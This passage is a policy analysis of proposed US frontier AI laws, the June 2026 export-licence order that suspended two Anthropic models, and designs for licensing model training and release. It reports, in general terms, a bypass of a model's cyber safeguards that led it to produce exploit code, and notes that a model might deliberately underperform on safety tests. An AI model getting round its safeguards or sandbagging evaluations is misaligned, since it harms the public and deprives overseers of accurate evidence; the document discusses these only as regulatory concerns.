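In one respect this power is stronger than the European Commission's. The Secretary could stop a company that had followed every rule, while the Commission must first find, at least provisionally, that the provider has broken the AI Act. The order would also cover the developer's fine-tuned versions of the model. It could do little about an open-weight model, because it binds only the developer, its affiliates and people who knowingly act with them, not others who have already downloaded a copy.

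### The Senate draft

In September 2026 three senators were negotiating another bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the bill would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court.

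The negotiators were John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. They had not settled how much power the government should have or who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test models. The bill would start to resemble a licensing law if government experts had to test each model before its release, but would be closer to the FRONTIER Act if developers ran the tests and officials intervened only when the results alarmed them.

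### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic has privately circulated a third proposal in Congress. Politico revealed it on 16 October 2026, and an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed that it turns the company's June policy framework into a bill, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the framework would cover developers of very large models if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. The laboratory with huge spending and little revenue would therefore be covered, though it would escape most of the FRONTIER Act.

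Covered developers would test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators would register with the department and assess each developer regularly. Developers could pay the evaluators directly if the payment did not depend on the result.

The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring over 50 people, or of causing damage above $1 billion. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. An evaluator that found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that the department could not stop the model itself and would have to ask a federal judge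 in the District of Columbia to suspend it. No other federal agency or official could suspend it either.

| | FRONTIER Act (July text) | Senate draft | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Licensed by the Commerce Department | Undecided in September | Registered with the Commerce Department |
| Who stops a model | The Secretary of Commerce | The government, with its exact powers undecided | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
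| When a court is involved | After the order, if the developer appeals | After the decision, if the developer appeals | Before any suspension |
| State laws | Bars state duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Overrides state AI laws | Overrides some laws on the same three subjects |

### Is the bar too high, and does it matter who wrote it?

The 50-person figure has drawn the most anger. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that critics called the proposal autocratic and said it let technology firms decide how many deaths are acceptable. Baker Botts notes that no incident the leading laboratories have disclosed so far caused deaths on that scale or $1 billion in damage.

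Part of this criticism misreads the test. The test concerns the risk of harm, so the government would not have to wait for 50 people to die. Anthropic did not invent the figures. California already used them in SB 53, and the FRONTIER Act uses them for its emergency orders, so an objection to the numbers alone applies to both bills.

However, California's SB 53 uses these numbers to determine which dangers a company must plan for and write about, and a high figure keeps that paperwork focused on the worst cases. When the same figure determines whether the government can intervene at all, it excludes serious harms that fall below it. A model likely to kill 40 people would not qualify for intervention. A model that enabled a thousand separate frauds of $2 million each would not qualify under the FRONTIER Act either, because the $2 billion in losses would not come from a single incident.

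I think the word "imminent" is a bigger obstacle than either number. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he feared that AI agents acting together might seize "the entire internet" in the next six to twelve months. If he is right, the danger is foreseeable and the damage would easily exceed $1 billion, but a judge might not call something six months away imminent. The reported test also includes no minimum probability. The developer's lawyers would argue that a 1% chance of killing 100,000 people was not an imminent danger, even though it amounts to 1,000 expected deaths.

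Having to go to a judge first makes the imminence problem worse, because the Commerce Department would have to assemble its evidence before it could act, and a released open-weight model cannot be recalled. But a suspension could cost a company and its customers a lot of money, which is a reason to involve a judge, and a president can pressure a member of his own cabinet more easily than a court. A compromise would allow a short administrative order that lapsed unless a judge confirmed it within days.

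The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* raises the other objection, that the draft comes from a company it would regulate. Anthropic answers that its policies are "sensible" and match what it had already published. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier laboratories had done, but he also called it "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act.

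Companies often draft bills, and a company that trains frontier models knows things about testing them that congressional staff do not. The provisions that help the company deserve the closest examination. An American export order forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, and its draft bill would prevent federal agencies from suspending models on their own authority. That limit might be good policy, but Anthropic has an obvious interest in it. Other parts of the draft, such as outside evaluation, would cost the company money.

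### Whether Congress should override the states

All three proposals would preempt, or override, some state laws. The dispute over preemption predates them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

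The administration has also put pressure on states directly. In February the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that a state frontier safety bill by the Republican Doug Fiefia was "unfixable". The bill used the 10²⁶ threshold and would have given developers 15 days to report incidents. It had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules already override some state AI laws. The privacy group EPIC replied that neither the president nor the commission can cancel a state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). An act of Congress could override state laws, so the wording of the bills there matters.

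Obernolte and Trahan first proposed a much broader override. Their discussion draft of 4 June, the Great American AI Act, would have imposed a three-year block on state laws about how companies build models. A safety group complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Twelve days after the draft, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the block. Fiefia, who signed the letter, was still arguing in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

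The FRONTIER Act is narrower. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and apply their general laws. Trahan's office says it aimed the clause at SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. California could argue that duties in force since January 2026 are not "new".

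Technology companies want a single national rulebook. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the trade group counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. The group estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, so it is weak evidence.

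The argument about conflicting rules is also weaker for frontier safety than for AI in general. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group, cited laws that require websites to check users' ages while restricting the personal data needed to do so. A company may be unable to obey both requirements. By contrast, a developer that reports an incident within New York's 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline. It still has to file forms with several offices, but that is a small expense for companies of this size.

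The better argument for one federal law is that a federal agency can hire specialists no state could afford, see classified intelligence and deal with foreign governments. Fiefia himself thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state borders. The danger is that Congress replaces the state laws with something weaker and then does not return to the subject for years. Anthropic wrote in June that "absent a strong federal law", states should keep full authority to legislate, so its support for overriding state laws depends on how strong the federal law is.

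On 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which a state law would survive if it was more protective than the federal one. Courts may struggle to apply this, because a law can be stricter in one way and more lenient in another. California gives developers more time to report incidents than the FRONTIER Act would, but its framework duties cover some companies that the federal bill would leave out. For example, a retailer with $600 million in annual revenue that had trained one model above 10²⁶ FLOP but spent only $200 million on AI in three years would count as large under California's law but not under the bill. A judge would have to compare the laws duty by duty or decide which is more protective overall.

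### Where the bills stand after the elections

None of the three proposals has become law. The current Congress ends in January 2027, and any bill it has not passed expires. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote in December on a package that might include it (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Unless Congress moves very quickly, the bill's sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

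The new version will probably be stricter. Besides the floor for state laws, Trahan wants broader incident reporting and new disclosure and audit duties for companies that use AI to build better AI with little human involvement. She had not released the full text by the end of November. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Lau and colleagues report that Trahan may go ahead without him. The bill had 11 cosponsors from both parties in mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Frank Pallone, a Democrat from New Jersey, is in line to chair the committee mainly responsible for it, according to Keith's *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (2026).

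Losing Obernolte's support could make a federal bill harder to pass. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, so the Democrats need at least four Republicans, and President Trump can veto any bill that passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate. A law that keeps stronger state rules appeals more to Democrats but gives Republicans and the industry less of what they wanted from a federal bill.

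The Senate draft is in a weaker position. Thune will no longer lead the majority, Cruz will no longer chair the Commerce Committee, and the negotiators had published no text when Reuters described their plans in September. In November, Baker Botts described Anthropic's proposal as an early, private draft. A member of Congress would have to introduce it before it could advance. States may act before Congress does. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, and Fiefia, now elected to Utah's Senate, plans to bring his bill back in the coming session.

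## The export licence imposed on two Anthropic models in June 2026

No American statute requires a licence to release an AI model, but for 18 days in June 2026 Anthropic needed an export licence before any foreigner could use its two newest models. The Commerce Department imposed the requirement in a private letter under export-control law. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of that law against a particular frontier model.

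### From release to shutdown and back

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, blocks most requests related to cyberattacks, including many harmless ones. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

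The government then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable's safeguards. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that Anthropic had to apply for a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", anywhere in the world, "until further notice". A foreign person is anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, so the term included some of Anthropic's own staff. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and gave no reasons.

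Anthropic switched off both models for everyone within hours, including Americans, who could still lawfully use them. It explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Business customers made this harder, because a bank's software might send Fable requests from hundreds of employees, and Anthropic would have had to know which of them were foreign.

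Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew this would happen and wanted the model off the market altogether. One official had told Axios that the administration tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, which fits that explanation.

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, allowing a list of "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 without a licence. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the letter, which also exempted foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first, for users the government had approved. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

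### What Anthropic agreed to

Lutnick never announced that he had granted a licence. He exempted some users from the requirement and then withdrew it, in return for promises from Anthropic. In the letter quoted by The Indian Express (2026), he wrote that the company had agreed to:

- detect and address security risks in the models proactively
- work "diligently" with the government on protocols, standards and releases, for these models and future ones
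- tell the government about any malicious activity

These terms are vague, and they reach further than the original order because they cover models Anthropic had not yet built. Anthropic's post is more specific. For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, the company will give the government early access to the model and its safeguards, and assign staff to help with testing. It will also report serious bypasses of its safeguards, share new safeguards for testing and provide computing power for government research.

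Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more of the harmless requests that software developers make during ordinary programming.

Officials kept some influence over Mythos after the licence requirement ended. On 30 June Anthropic was still coordinating with them on which other partners could have access. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reported in July that only approved American institutions could use it.

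### The "is informed" letter

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers American export controls on technology with both civilian and military uses. It can require a company to get a licence for a particular export by sending it an "is informed" letter. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new regulation. BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

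Lutnick cited two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

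The second power is a poor fit for the order. Fable's reported abilities could plausibly interest a foreign intelligence service, but Lutnick's order also covered people such as a teacher in Norway or a Canadian engineer in Seattle. Mayer Brown finds no precedent for using these powers to require a licence for every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose.

### Whether using a model is an export

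If a company in the United States gives controlled technology or source code to a foreign employee there, US export law treats this as an export to the employee's home country, known as a "deemed export". Letting that employee work directly with a model's parameters would probably count. But an ordinary Fable user receives only the model's answers, while the parameters stay on the provider's servers.

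| What the company does | Export under earlier practice? | Licence needed under the June letter? |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the parameters to a server in France | Probably | Yes |
| Lets a French employee in California work with the parameters | Probably, as a deemed export | Yes |
| Answers a question from a user in France | No | Yes |
| Answers a question from a French student in California | No | Yes |

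Almost everyone affected was only asking the model questions, so the order depended on treating the answers, or access to the model itself, as an export. BIS had said that remote access to software was not an export in opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls. The bill suggests that BIS did not already have that power, though Congress sometimes passes laws to settle a doubtful point.

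Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how the government might argue that access to the model gives away its technology, since a foreign company can use the model's answers to train a copy, a process called distillation. But the regulations exclude compiled software from the deemed-export rule, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make access to Fable a deemed export.

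Rozenshtein suggests a different argument, that instructions for a cyberattack might qualify as technology even if the model does not. Export law defines technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. His argument would justify controlling some of Fable's answers, but it is a weaker basis for an order that named the whole model and did not identify any controlled item its answers would help someone build.

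Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued the US government over the order on 23 June, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It dropped the case when access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No court therefore ruled on the order, and the government can still claim the same power.

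### What officials feared, and what Anthropic found

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, gave the fullest public defence of the order. He said a trusted partner had shown that the bypass made a cyber weapon workable, and that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He said Anthropic refused, so officials used export controls as a last resort. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness".

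Anthropic described something much less serious in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and that the model found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic also said that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that no tester had found a "universal" bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

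Anthropic concedes in the later post that in one case Fable had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability, a detail missing from this first account. It reports that at least eight other models, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

If those results are right, they are strong evidence that the examples in Amazon's report added little to what attackers could already do. A skilled attacker might still have got something worse from Fable with the same method. Anthropic also ran the comparison itself and had an interest in the result. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so the original warning is harder to dismiss as a rival's trick.

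The bypass also does not explain why the order covered Mythos 5. That model had fewer safeguards by design, and Anthropic gave access only to partners it chose, so a flaw in the public version's safeguards was a weak reason to cut them off.

### Who assessed the risk

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, answered questions about the order at a House hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter with the White House. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model.

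When asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department. This division of labour is sensible because CAISI tests AI models and BIS mainly handles trade. But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts could be true, because strong safeguards may still have a gap that worries officials. Without CAISI's findings from before 12 June, outsiders cannot tell whether its experts recommended the order or someone else made that decision.

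Kessler also confirmed that no other department had reviewed the letter, and said that none had to. The departments of State, Defense and Energy review export licence applications, but an "is informed" letter does not need their formal approval. Imposing the licence requirement on Anthropic was therefore procedurally easier than granting the company a licence would have been.

### The voluntary scheme that came first

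Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that ruled out creating a licensing system and set up a voluntary scheme instead. Some officials had earlier talked about an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press.

Agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the scheme. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of cyber capabilities to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The capability threshold may therefore stay secret, although officials can share their assessments with developers. Developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners.

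The executive order states that "nothing in this section" authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. This wording did not protect Anthropic, because Lutnick relied on export law, not the order. Another clause leaves government departments' existing powers intact, and a third says nobody can use the order to sue the government.

Kessler's testimony also casts doubt on how voluntary the scheme is. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Developers can lawfully decline to take part, but they know the government imposed an export licence on two of Anthropic's models.

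### OpenAI's staggered release

OpenAI was the next company to release a leading model, and it cooperated. Two White House offices asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first such request to an American company before a launch. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that officials would approve access "customer by customer".

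On 26 June, the day Mythos partly returned, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI supplied the names and the government gave feedback. In OpenAI's tests, the model had found the beginnings of attacks on the Firefox and Chrome browsers but had not produced a working attack. OpenAI described the limited release as a short-term step that should not become the "long-term default".

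OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public 13 days later, on 9 July. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said that the government had given it a green light, and Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. OpenAI avoided the sudden shutdown of a service that customers were already using, but in practice it had waited for official approval that no law required.

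### The case for acting by letter

The Commerce Department restricted Fable three days after its release, while Congress takes months or years to pass a law. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless, sets out a defence of acting this quickly. On this view, if a bypass does give strangers a powerful tool for cyberattacks, each extra day gives them more time to use it, so the cautious course is to stop the export first and settle the technical merits later.

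Keeping the details from the public could also be justified, because publishing them might have taught attackers how to get round the safeguards. That reason does not justify withholding them from Anthropic, which needed them to fix the problem.

Within three weeks, the order did lead Anthropic to block the reported technique and promise the government earlier access to future models. But Anthropic says it was already testing Fable with the government before the launch, so officials might have got much of this by asking. Sacks's claim that they asked first and Anthropic refused is therefore central to the defence of the order. Anthropic's statement of 12 June does not mention any such request.

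For an open-weight model, though, even a letter sent three days after release would have come too late.

### Licensing by discretion

The legal scholar Jonathan Iwry called the government's approach "a backdoor licensing regime" (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, described an "informal" regime with "no consistent rules". Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but objected that it should do so through a fair and transparent process set out in law. The company has since drafted a bill that would require a judge's approval.

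The government had published no standard, so Anthropic could not tell what would satisfy it. If the problem was the bypass, as Sacks said, a better classifier would solve it. But the official who spoke to Axios said the model had to stay locked down until the government's own national security systems were better protected, which was beyond Anthropic's control. A demand for safeguards that nobody can get round would also be impossible to meet, since Anthropic and Reddie both think no developer can currently build them.

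A workable standard would have to distinguish serious bypasses from trivial ones. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each bypass on four points:

- how much it adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how easily someone can turn it into a real attack
- how easily others can find it

On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first, because weaker models could do the same things. A regulator could publish the score at which it would act, so that companies could argue about the evidence instead of guessing what would trigger action. The companies should not set that score alone, because they would bear the cost of a strict one.

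The restrictions had no timetable. They ended after 18 days, but nobody outside the government could have known that on 12 June. A customer with a contract to fulfil had to decide whether to wait or rebuild its product around another model. President Macron of France warned at the G7 summit that if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight, it would hurt both the economies that rely on American AI and the companies that sell it. Chinese regulators also set no deadline for deciding on a filing, but their review normally happens before customers depend on the product.

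Critics complained that the informal system had no appeal process. Legion did sue, asking a court to intervene, but the order ended before a judge decided anything. A government could therefore use short orders to shut down one model after another without a court ever ruling on whether it has that power.

These gaps also make favouritism hard to rule out. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in the year, after a dispute over military use of its models. Federal judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism, according to Fortune (2026). Her ruling concerned a different department and does not show that Lutnick had the same motive. But if he had published a standard and his reasons, outsiders could check whether he treated Anthropic as he would have treated any other developer.

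Altman's objection was narrower. He wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers" (CNA). Choosing customers can make sense for a tool like Mythos, since a power company defending its network needs it more than most. But each approval gives a company an advantage over its competitors. Without published criteria, a rejected company cannot tell whether officials thought it insecure, unimportant or politically unfriendly.

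### Later use of the power

As of early December 2026, no second letter restricting an AI model appears to have become public. This is weak evidence that BIS has not sent one, because the letters are private. The first became public on the day it arrived only because Anthropic announced it. A developer that received a letter before launch might delay its model without saying why.

In November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did regulate remote access to chips. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the aim is to stop companies from avoiding export restrictions by using data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that, under the rule, data centres need a licence to provide "significant" computing power from advanced American chips to companies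 headquartered in China or certain other countries.

BIS published this rule, and it applies to every company in the same position. It took effect on the day of publication, 19 November, so a published rule need not take long to apply once it is written. BIS could do something similar for models. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS identify the technical features that worry it and add them to the public control list, so that every developer knows when it needs a licence.

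## Proposals for a licence to train or release a model

A licensing law would set out in public what the Commerce Department demanded of Anthropic by private letter. Three years before that letter, on 16 May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke the licence of a company that broke its safety standards. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed design for a system of approval before release, also lists Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jason Matheny, who headed the research organisation RAND, among supporters of the idea. By May 2025 Altman had changed his mind, and told senators that requiring government approval for powerful models would be disastrous for America's lead.

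Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a short framework for a licensing law in September 2023. Companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, would have to register with an independent oversight body and get a licence from it. To qualify, they would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before release, governing data and reporting incidents.

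These conditions concerned the company's procedures. The framework did not specify what would happen to a model that did badly in its tests, so a company with all four programmes in place might have kept its licence and released the model anyway.

### A licence to deploy and a licence to develop

Two months before that framework, Anderljung and colleagues distinguished a licence to release a model from a licence to build one. Their deployment licence resembles the approval of a medicine, because the developer must show that the finished product meets safety standards. Depending on the assessed risk, the developer could release the model freely, release it with safeguards or not release it. They suggest that a development licence could be added to cover theft and internal misuse before release.

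They would reserve licensing for activities where the evidence points to possible large-scale harm and weaker rules look inadequate. In 2023 they thought that licensing the models then on sale would burden developers more than the risk justified. They also wanted the government to help smaller companies with the cost of complying. Specialised models, such as one that designs toxic compounds, would fall under separate rules.

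Yet Anderljung and colleagues also advised regulators to assume that the next generation of models could be dangerous, because new abilities can appear without warning. This advice is hard to reconcile with waiting for evidence. The best evidence that a model is dangerous comes from testing it after it has been trained, so a development licence has to rest on forecasts or on what slightly weaker models can do.

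### One model's route to approval

*Certified Safe* models its proposal on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves new types of aircraft. The proposal would cover any model whose planned training compute exceeds "some large threshold". Suppose Congress set that threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, and the developer from earlier sections wanted to train the larger version of its model, which takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 217 days on its 16,000 chips.

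The developer first applies for a Training Authorization by describing the model, giving a timetable and estimating how the model's abilities will grow during training. It also agrees safety and security measures with the regulator, who verifies that they are in place. If the developer had promised to encrypt the model's parameters and inspectors found an unencrypted copy, the regulator would have a reason to refuse the authorization. In the EU, by contrast, the same developer could notify the Commission and start training.

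During training, the regulator monitors the run and writes the Certification Basis, a list of requirements the model must meet before release. The developer plans experiments to prove that the model meets each one. One requirement might be that the model does not raise novices' success rate at a dangerous laboratory task by more than half. The developer could test this by giving one group of novices the model and another group only the internet, then comparing their success rates.

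*Certified Safe* also recommends testing partly trained copies of a model, known as checkpoints, to find out how predictable its progress is. For example, if the developer forecast that the model would solve 20% of a set of hacking problems by day 100 and it solves 45%, the regulator has good reason to distrust the developer's other forecasts and to add requirements.

After training, the developer shows that the model complies, and the regulator verifies the experiments and checks the results against the list. If novices with the model do twice as well as novices without it, the model fails that item and the developer cannot lawfully release it. The developer could add safeguards and repeat the experiment. It could not change the risk tier because the regulator wrote the requirement, whereas the EU's Code of Practice would let the developer change it.

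A model that passes gets a deployment card, which sets the legal conditions of release, and instructions for continued safety. The card might limit some biology functions to vetted laboratories, and the instructions might require the developer to watch for misuse and keep the parameters secure.

Writing the requirements during training saves time because the regulator has seven months to prepare and the developer knows early what it must prove. Licensing also gives the developer a strong reason to answer the regulator quickly and fully, since it earns nothing from the new model until it has the licence. By contrast, a provider whose model is already on sale keeps earning money while it drafts a reply to the AI Office's request for test records.

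*Certified Safe* discusses several weaknesses in the design. The developer's staff could use the finished model before the regulator approves it, and no customer would notice. The report recommends stronger protection for whistleblowers, who may be the only people able to expose this. Compute may also be a poor filter, for the reasons critics of the EU threshold give. Slow reviews could delay useful products, particularly if the agency is short of specialists.

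A list of requirements also covers only the dangers that people have thought of, so a model with a dangerous capability that nobody tested for can still meet every requirement.

### What medicines, aircraft and reactors have that AI lacks

American drug licensing began after a mass poisoning in 1937 that a simple test would have prevented. The drug company S.E. Massengill had checked only the flavour, appearance and fragrance of a liquid medicine before selling it. The medicine contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, and killed more than 100 people. A 1938 law required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only 60 days to block it. Congress extended the period to 180 days in 1962 and required trials to test whether drugs work, as *Certified Safe* recounts.

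The deadline matters as much as the evidence. If a product can go on sale because officials did not object in time, they again bear part of the burden of proof. An AI licensing law would have to specify what happens when officials miss a deadline. Automatic approval could let a dangerous model through because the office was overworked, but without a deadline a company could wait indefinitely, as applicants in China can.

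Drug regulators now rely mainly on controlled trials, in which similar patients receive either the drug or an alternative. AI evaluators can borrow this method to measure how much a model helps novices. It works less well for showing that a failure is rare. If a test produces no failures in *n* independent trials, the highest failure rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is roughly:

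3 ÷ *n*

If a model refuses all 3,000 dangerous requests in a developer's test, its true failure rate could still be 1 in 1,000. If users sent 100,000 such requests a day, the model could answer 100 of them.

The formula also requires the test requests to be a random sample of what users will ask. An attacker will rewrite a request until the model answers, whereas a patient taking a drug does not try to make it fail. Once someone publishes a method that works, the failure rate in the test no longer predicts the failure rate in use.

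Aircraft regulators have stronger evidence because engineers understand why aeroplanes stay in the air. Engineers can calculate the load on a wing, bend a real wing until it breaks and compare the two results. Nobody can yet predict what a model will do by examining its parameters. *Certified Safe* presents the safety record of American commercial aviation as a result of licensing, with two deaths between 2010 and 2024 and over ten million flights a year. In January 2025, a collision between an airliner and an army helicopter killed 67 people in Washington, although a mid-air collision is weak evidence against the way the FAA approves aircraft designs.

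The Boeing 737 MAX is much better evidence. The FAA certified it in 2017, and two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people. The American figures exclude these deaths because the crashes happened abroad. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees and had not fully understood a flight-control program that could act on a single faulty sensor. An AI regulator would depend even more on developers, because developers know far more about their models than officials do.

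Nuclear regulation is the closest parallel to separate licences for training and release. American power companies traditionally needed one permit to build a reactor and another licence to run it, so a company could spend billions on a plant and then fail to get the operating licence. In 1989 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission added a combined licence, which settles most questions before construction. An AI regulator could not easily copy the combined licence, because a finished reactor should match its drawings, while a developer learns much of what its model can do only after training it.

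Reactor engineers also estimate the chance of an accident from the failure rates of individual parts. If a pump and its backup each fail once in 1,000 demands, both fail together once in a million, provided the failures are independent. The backup generators at Fukushima did not fail independently in 2011, because one tsunami flooded most of them. Two AI safeguards can also fail together, for instance when a disguised request gets past both the model and the classifier that screens its answers. Engineers have decades of data on pumps, but nobody has comparable figures for safeguards that developers replace every few months.

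AI evaluations can therefore support a decision to refuse a licence better than a decision to grant one. If a model writes a working attack during a test, it has that ability, and a regulator could reasonably refuse a licence on that basis. Failing the test is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because the testers may have prompted it badly or the model may have underperformed deliberately. The title *Certified Safe* implies more than current tests can show. A more accurate certificate would state that competent testers had looked for particular dangers and not found them.

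Weak evidence does not by itself rule out licensing. American drug companies first had to submit safety evidence in 1938, ten years before the first modern randomised drug trial, of streptomycin for tuberculosis, was published. Having to prove their products safe gave companies a reason to develop better tests. But even in 1938 laboratories could detect an ordinary poison by feeding it to animals, while AI evaluators have no equally dependable test for risks such as a model deceiving its users.

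### Enforcing a licence through chips and cloud providers

An unlicensed training run is hard to detect from outside, but it needs thousands of specialised chips for months. A few companies design nearly all of these chips, and many developers rent them from cloud providers. A law could require cloud providers to check that a large customer has a licence before supplying it, much as banks check who is opening an account.

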